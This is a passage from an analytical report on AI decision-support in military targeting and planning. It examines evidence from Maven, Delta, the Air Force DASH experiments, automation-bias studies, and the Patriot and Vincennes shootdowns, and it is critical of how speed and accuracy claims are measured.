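The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

Better software probably accounts for much of this difference, but the comparison measures efficiency and gives no rate of wrong identifications. It also compares exercises, which used simulations and practice targets, with a real war, which involved civilians and an enemy who was trying to hide. Communications and sensors also improved in the twenty years between them. The comparison counts only the people in the cell, although at least 21 companies helped to build the system and some of their engineers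 worked beside the soldiers. A fairer test would give similar teams the same targets and decoys, with and without Maven, and count mistakes and outside help as well as hours.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people had to make all of these decisions, one person could spend 72 seconds on each. If two people had to check every target, each person could spend 36 seconds on it.

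### NATO's version

NATO's Maven Smart System became fully operational on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, dates the announcement to 30 June. Some accounts say August, when NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reposted the announcement. The system connects the alliance's command software and can run different language models, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

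"Fully operational" here means that the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command. It is also cleared to run on classified networks. NATO (2026) says that the system automated the script and the opposing force's responses during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. About 550 people used it at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). This shows that the software works at scale, but not whether it helps commanders make better decisions.

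### Delta and the local commander

Delta grew out of a digital map that Ukrainian volunteers made for frontline troops, and it still gives local units a large role. Andreasen describes an operator who is watching thirty video feeds when an AI platform called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. The operator classifies the vehicle only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps just as "car", and publishes it to the shared map. A local commander who already has the authority can attack it without asking a distant headquarters.

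*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), quotes a battalion chief of staff who said the time from reporting a target to firing the first shells had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Shared data and delegated authority may explain as much of this drop as AI does.

A wrong label on a shared map can mislead many units at once. Delta reduces this danger by keeping the image, the time and the reporter's name with each object, so a drone crew can check for itself or ask the person who saw it. This shares the reasoning as well as the conclusions, provided that people have time to use it. *Human vs Machine*, from The Cipher Brief, warns that experience with Delta and Avengers shows how quickly human oversight can be stretched.

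Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers finds 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. The 70% figure doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't be used on its own to work out how many alerts are correct.

Delta may also influence decisions through rewards. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that troops logged 200,218 hits in June 2026 under a programme that rewards the most successful drone units. A crew choosing between two targets may well consider which one counts for more, even if the software recommends neither.

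### Planning with language models

Thunderforge applies AI to campaign planning, which comes before target selection. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had hired the US company Scale AI to combine language models with simulations and war games. The first users were to be the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, play through a plan and refine the proposed courses of action (Lovelace, 2025). *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which the US Air Force also used AI for this task.

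Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to shorten planning time by 36%. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Breaking Defense item about the company's e-book. It reports that an unnamed research organisation found teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results at least as good. But mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its task requires, is only one part of planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time, cutting it by 36% shortens planning by 9%.

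### When a recommendation becomes a decision

A commander may be free to choose any of three courses of action, but a staff or a program has already discarded the others. The reasons may be harder to find when a program discards an option, and the same reasons may apply in every headquarters that uses it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this second problem "algorithmic monoculture". They fear it will remove the differences of view that let people notice what a shared model misses.

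The order of a list can also contain a moral judgement. Suppose a program ranks three ways to strike the launcher at the farm. It scores each one by adding the minutes until the strike to a penalty for each civilian at risk, and puts the lowest score first.

| Option | Minutes | Civilians at risk | Score if each civilian adds 1 | Score if each civilian adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from an aircraft | 6 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
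| Drone with a small warhead | 14 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Artillery | 10 | 6 | 16 | 34 |

The aircraft ranks first when the penalty is low, but the drone overtakes it once the penalty passes about 2.7. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how many minutes of delay a civilian's safety is worth, and the commander may never see that number. The list includes only ways to strike, so it omits jamming the crew's radio and continuing to watch.

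According to CSIS, Maven's algorithm ranks the forces that could carry out a strike but not the targets. A person still chooses the target, though image-recognition software has already influenced which objects that person considers. Bondar and Mande of CSIS expect software like this to start selecting and engaging targets without an operator soon. A force could come close to this without changing any rule if its commanders began approving the first option every time.

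Several precautions could slow this down. A staff could write down its own preferred option before seeing the software's list. The display could show the software's penalty for civilian harm, let the commander change it, and list the options the software rejected. These precautions all take time, which the software was meant to save, so they make the most sense where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

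Approval records alone are weak evidence of whether a commander is still weighing the options. A commander who accepts the first option 98 times in 100 may have stopped weighing them, or the software may be very good at ranking them. Instructors could test this in training by occasionally putting a plainly bad option at the top.

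## Do people plan faster and better with AI than without it?

If a commander keeps approving the first option, the consequences depend partly on how good the options are. In US Air Force experiments in 2025 and 2026, software produced plans much faster than people did, and in one experiment the best program's plans were workable about twice as often as people's. The published results don't show whether people using such software make better plans than the software alone. Research on other kinds of work suggests they often don't.

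### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls most of these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A unit called the Shadow Operations Center–Nellis hosts them in Las Vegas. In each two-week sprint, programmers from the unit and several companies write software for a narrow task, often sitting beside the battle managers who will use it. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The tasks come from an Air Force scheme that splits command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

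DASH 1, held in April 2025, focused on choosing what to do with something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software from five teams. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that people decided seven times faster on average with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar level of error. But the battle managers always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

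DASH 2 followed in July 2025. Seven teams wrote software to choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target, and the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced results in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

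Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads the experiments, gave different numbers. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes. That is roughly three times as many options, not 30 times as many, though he may have been describing one problem or one tool.

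General Claude also said that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The general told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that software might, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. This is compatible with the official claim of similar accuracy, because people make mistakes too. But an expert may take longer to notice this kind of error than an absurd plan.

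The task in DASH 3, held in September 2025, was to produce whole courses of action. For a bomber, this could mean several routes to the target, each with its own refuelling, reconnaissance and protection from air defences. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The report also says that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's options.

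In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting forces. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's account of one team, and it has the same problem with practice as DASH 1. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, described only "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) because analysts were still working on the data.

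Another DASH took place in July 2026. A caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the task as building tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The organisers compared baseline runs with runs that used companies' software, and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's official account of the same title gives no figures for speed or viability.

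### What the speed figures measure

The reported gains range from fivefold to several hundredfold, largely because some figures time the software and others time the people using it.

| Experiment | What the faster time covers | Without AI | With AI | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | People with software | Not given | Not given | 7 times |
| DASH 2 (General Claude) | Software only | 16 minutes for three plans | 8 seconds for ten plans | 120 times, or 400 times per plan |
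| DASH 3 | Software only | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | At least 19 times |
| MASH (Captain Sochia) | People with software | 50 to 60 minutes per task | About 10 minutes per task | 5 or 6 times |

Ohlund gave yet another figure for DASH 2, saying that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Whichever number is right, the gains are much smaller when timing continues until a person has finished. A fivefold gain would still let a staff handle five problems in the time it now spends on one, or give each problem more thought. But a headquarters that planned its day around the 400-fold figure would get far less done than it expected. These figures also don't show whether faster decisions win wars.

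### How solid is the 97%?

The DASH 3 result compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The best human crew presumably did better than 48%, and the average tool did worse than 97%. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results also rewards luck. If seven equally good tools each had an 80% chance of producing a viable plan and each submitted 20 plans, the top score would be about 91% on average.

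Henley's account does not give the number of plans either. If 97% meant 29 plans out of 30, the tool's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to almost 100%. If it meant 291 out of 300, the range would be 94% to 99%. The gap between 97% and 48% is unlikely to be all luck, but its true size could be quite different.

Ohlund described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, put them under stress and allowed them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the data, adjusted the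 spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The 97% therefore partly reflects the work of the people who prepared the data, who might not have time to do this in a war.

Still, the people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the problems were new to both. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best software retained all of them. Real wars are stressful and full of unfamiliar problems, so a tool that works well in those conditions has an advantage. The experiment is fairly good evidence that software can help an overloaded crew working outside its specialty, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

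The whole battle was simulated, and the simulator could not fully include weather. Staff added the effects of weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. General Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 was one that used a weapon unable to cope with cloud. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore poor evidence that developers have fixed that kind of mistake.

The result also depends on who decided that a plan was viable. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither it nor Henley identifies the judges, gives their criteria or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software. Such judgements are difficult even for specialists. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four trained military planners judged whether pieces of planning work met 190 specific requirements, and they split two against two on 26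 of them. A viable plan also isn't necessarily a good one. Three hundred valid ways to strike a target may be mostly small variations on the same mediocre idea.

### From making plans to checking them

General Claude expects that a person will have to check machine-made plans "for the foreseeable future". None of the published DASH results gives a separate time for this. If a planner needed five minutes per plan, the thirty plans that software can produce in a minute would take 150 minutes to check. The delay would move from making plans to checking them, and the whole process would take far longer than the 19 minutes people needed in DASH 3. Checking all 300 solutions to one DASH 2 problem would take 25 hours.

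Planners don't have to check every plan. One who needs only a single workable plan can stop at the first viable one, which takes just over five minutes on average if 97% of the plans are viable and about seven if 70% are. This saves a lot of time but gives up the choice among thirty plans. Checking only the software's top three takes 15 minutes and keeps some choice, though planners then see only the plans the software ranks highest. Thirty planners could also check thirty plans in five minutes, but few headquarters can spare that many. Plans made by people also need checking, especially if only 48% of them are viable.

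Checks also miss flaws. Suppose a planner catches two thirds of the flawed plans and never rejects a good one. If 70% of a tool's plans are viable, one in eight approved plans will still be flawed. If 97% are viable, about one in a hundred will be. Improving the software may therefore improve the final plan more than adding another check would, at least where the flaws are hard to see.

One way to shorten the checking is to give the software narrow jobs. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that operators can then keep "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. Another way is to automate part of the check. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to build simulation into command software so that commanders could try out courses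 of action during live operations. A simulation could quickly rule out a plan in which an aircraft runs out of fuel, but it would miss the cloud if its designers had left out weather.

### Planning before the options exist

The DASH tools began with a defined problem. A staff often has to work out what the problem is, a part of planning called mission analysis, and language models are much less reliable at this. Scale AI's MA-Bench tests them on it with ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the models' briefs, and another AI model judged whether each brief met them.

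The best of twenty models got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the briefs met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know before deciding, meeting 31% of the requirements.

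About six in ten failures were omissions. In the checking example, a planner can compare a stated fuel figure with a table in five minutes, but may have to reread all the documents to find what a brief has left out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included no briefs written by people, which can take a planning team a week or more to produce, so the scores can't show whether a staff would have done better.

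Combining tools can also make them less reliable. If each of three linked tools gave a correct result 90% of the time, and no later tool could repair an earlier error, the chain would be right only 73% of the time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents undermine many of the assumptions behind them. Components that each give valid outputs may conflict when combined, and an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a week after its test. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH 1 tools as agents, so these problems probably apply to at least part of the series. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about bounded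 missions, which is roughly what a single DASH measures.

### Is the pair better than the better partner?

The Air Force compared people alone with people using software, and published separate figures for what the software produced. It has not reported how the plans people finally chose compared with the software's first choice, so we cannot tell whether the people improved the plans, made them worse or only approved them.

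Most experiments on AI assistance don't test how well the AI does alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI, producing 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary), which means an average person with AI would outperform roughly 70% of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

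An earlier analysis by the same researchers, in 2024, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a similar pattern. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If the DASH 3 figures are right, the best tool was much better than the typical operator at producing viable plans, a situation in which adding a person has tended to lower performance.

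The DASH 3 figures can illustrate how this happens. Suppose a planner replaces one in ten machine-made plans with their own, without being able to tell good machine plans from bad ones. The share of viable plans falls from 97% with the software alone to about 92%, still far above the 48% people achieved alone. Even a planner who caught every bad plan would lower the overall share if they also rejected more than about 3% of the good ones.

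Much of the harm comes from replacing rejected plans with ones the planner writes. If the planner instead asked the software for another plan, and that plan still had a 97% chance of being viable, checking would help whenever the planner rejected a larger share of the bad plans than of the good ones. So people may contribute more by deciding when to ask again than by rewriting plans. Experiments on trust can test whether soldiers can tell when to reject a machine's advice.

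The results behind these averages varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a pooled estimate implies little about any particular use. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, so the 0.53 estimate may be too high. The studies measured task performance, but a commander also has legal duties and may know about political aims that no score includes.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they could not tell from their data whether the division caused the improvement. In a headquarters, software might work out routes, fuel and timings while officers decide what the commander still needs to know. Models scored poorly on that second job in MA-Bench, so it makes sense to give it to officers if they do it better than the models. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same documents.

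## Do soldiers rely on machine advice too much or too little?

Soldiers reviewing a machine's plans have accepted bad ones and rejected good ones, and there is too little evidence to say which mistake they make more often. In the most direct experiment so far, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Both groups mostly kept their first answers, whether the advice came from an AI or a person, so the experiment is better evidence of how people treat advice in general than of distrust of machines.

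### Two kinds of misplaced trust

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two forms of it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst accepts the label "launcher" for a timber lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the analyst overlooks a real launcher in the middle of the screen because the software drew no box around it.

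People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Analysts might do this after falling for too many decoys.

A single bad outcome doesn't prove that soldiers rely on machine advice too much or too little. If a program is right 95% of the time and an analyst can't check its answers, following it is sensible, though the analyst will still be wrong one time in twenty. To judge whether people trust a machine too much, researchers need to know how reliable it is and what other information its users had.

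### Why accurate aids make people less watchful

Checking takes effort, and people do less of it when they rarely find errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After testing Tesla's Autopilot driving software in 2016, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, said he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

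Checking less carefully is not always harmful. Suppose two analysts each use a program to label 1,000 vehicles, and the one with the better program checks its labels much less carefully.

| | Less accurate program | More accurate program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in normal conditions | 90% | 99% |
| Share of mistakes the analyst catches | 60% | 10% |
| Mistakes left per 1,000 vehicles | 40 | 9 |
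| Mistakes left if accuracy drops to 80% | 80 | 180 |

In normal conditions, the analyst with the better program is less watchful but still ends up with fewer mistakes. If fog or a new kind of decoy makes both programs less accurate and the analysts don't change how carefully they check, the analyst with the better program lets through more than twice as many mistakes as the other. An enemy might therefore gain by leaving a program alone until its users have stopped checking it.

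### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft in an online experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same task in a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten trials followed, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After their first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and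 as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
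| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they divide by different numbers of trials. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. But the AI's advice was correct in about half of those trials, so this mistake was impossible in them. Dividing 20 by the remaining 258 or so gives about 8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18%. The regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, gives nearly the same results. The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people follow the software when it is wrong.

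The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so we would expect about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out the many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

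Removing those trials could change the comparison. Suppose the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. They would then have had no reason to switch in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice, and would have kept a wrong answer in about 30 of the other 59, or half. The same method suggests that the public kept a wrong answer in about 80% of such trials. These estimates are very rough, because the real trials were harder than practice and small changes in the assumptions shift the cadets' figure a lot. But they show that the groups could differ even though 44.4% and 45.1% are nearly identical.

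Participants were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Cadets switched 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results therefore show no sign of a particular aversion to algorithms, which should have led participants to follow the analyst more often.

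Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Caring about testing is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" advice was no more accurate. Cadets who trust such descriptions will be well calibrated only if the descriptions are accurate.

### Why did the cadets do better?

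Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and they scored 0.53 on an index of AI knowledge, compared with 0.27 for the public. The cadets were also more sceptical, with more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

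The difference could also come from skill, because the cadets were much better at the task from the start. The public's practice score of 52% is about what people would get by guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores come from only five pictures, so they are a crude measure of skill. In the same regression, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference.

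The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use between them. By 2025, many civilians had probably seen an AI make a confident mistake, so a new civilian sample might do better. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality.

Even if training does explain the difference, its effect may not carry over to a headquarters. The participants were students who spent about 12 minutes on a survey, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Nobody had to stay alert all night or answer to a senior officer who wanted a target. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, not whether cadets would miss an enemy aircraft that the AI had not flagged. Inattention probably leads more naturally to missing things than to errors of commission.

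In the earlier nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn found a different link between knowledge and reliance on AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make them trust it too much. But the researchers compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through a course. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study included few people who knew much about it.

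### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are older and far more experienced than cadets. In October 2023, the officers read descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control a person kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in each version, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

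Officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. They also trusted systems under manual control less than systems with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Trust averaged 0.70 for systems with maximum precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. International oversight increased trust, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

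These answers make it unlikely that senior officers will accept whatever a machine recommends. However, the officers knew from the survey how many civilians had died, which a commander can't know before a strike. The survey also measured attitudes rather than behavior, and an officer who reports distrusting AI may still approve its suggestions when tired. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. So the ratings don't show how often these officers would rely on machine advice too much or too little.

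### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 about ten days later, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile.

The Army had encouraged its crews to trust the system. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Army psychologist John Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

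Patriot had also earned its reputation in different conditions. It had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, but in 2003 it operated among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of combat included 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

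Others are more to blame than the crews, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, notes that Patriot's method of telling friends from foes had already performed poorly in training exercises, and nobody had fixed it properly.

### The Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to put human judgement first. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter. They shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

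The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had tracked the aircraft accurately. The mistake began when an operator briefly picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at the same airfield, and announced an F-14. Later, as the airliner climbed past 11,000 feet, a sailor reported that it was descending. The officer advising the captain passed this on without looking at the nearest console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

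The investigators thought some of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". Ding reports that later researchers put more blame on information overload and awkward displays. One theory is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the wrong aircraft's altitude.

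In both papers, Kahn and co-authors present the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting correct advice from a machine, and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. This seems to overstate what Aegis did. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The crew therefore had accurate height and speed readings, but no identification of the aircraft as an airliner to reject. They also trusted a machine too much at the start, when they concluded from one stray signal that they were facing a fighter.

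The case is still roughly the opposite of Patriot, because the system had the right data and people acted on something else. The investigators believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. But the case is a better example of people believing a colleague over an instrument than of aversion to algorithms. The two cases also don't show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer, because that would require knowing how often each prevented a mistake as well as how often it failed.

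### Which remedies have evidence?

**Training** probably helps, but nobody has shown which kind. The West Point result is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign cadets to different courses, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of who chooses to attend a military academy. The best experimental support comes from outside the armed forces, where Orchinik and Rand's one-paragraph warning roughly halved the effect of AI persuasion. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that crews need practice in recognising when a system is wrong as well as drills in operating it.

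Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a poor goal for that training, because a crew can be comfortable with a system that has stopped working. Calibrated trust would be a better goal, and instructors could measure it by giving trainees both good and bad advice.

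**Interface design** has more evidence behind it, although much of it comes from accidents. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer working on Aegis, argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His employer did not add it, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into a similar display. It would have been a cheap way to make a climb or descent hard to miss, though we can't know whether it would have saved the airliner.

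Adding information can also make things worse. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its pilots received so many warnings that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Extra alerts may not keep people attentive either. Tesla added some to two million cars in December 2023, but US regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and verify it independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

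Designers need to make these choices early. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that engineers make 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions while developing the initial concept, often before any operator has tried the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and it recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The argument seems right for basic features such as how a system identifies aircraft, but later software updates can improve a display.

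The Vincennes case most directly supports independent checking as a remedy. An inexperienced officer had replaced an experienced one, who moved to a seat beside the captain, and this removed a second check on the reports. Three other crew members agreed that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view separately. An independent checker has to look at the original data before hearing the conclusion being checked.

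Participants in the West Point experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may be one reason so few of them followed wrong advice. But the experiment did not test a version in which the advice came first, and committing to an answer could also make people stick to their own mistakes. A useful experiment would compare the two orders and count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they keep a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

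Requiring an extra approval does not ensure that anyone checks the machine's advice. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control of Patriot, but a crew still shot down the F/A-18. Even when someone assesses the situation correctly, that assessment may not affect the decision. On the Vincennes, someone called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship and turned his attention to another aircraft.

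## What happened when AI-supported targeting was used in Gaza and Iran?

In Gaza and Iran, people formally approved the strikes that software helped to plan, and most of the dispute is about how much judgment they exercised. One Israeli source claimed to have spent about 20 seconds on each name a program proposed, while Israel maintains that people made the key decisions. In Iran, US forces hit a school that an old intelligence record listed as a military building, killing about 120 children. US officials have told reporters that their colleagues ignored warnings and relied too much on AI. By 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the school strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings, though it had published its investigation of the Vincennes shootdown in the same year as that incident.

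### Gospel and Lavender

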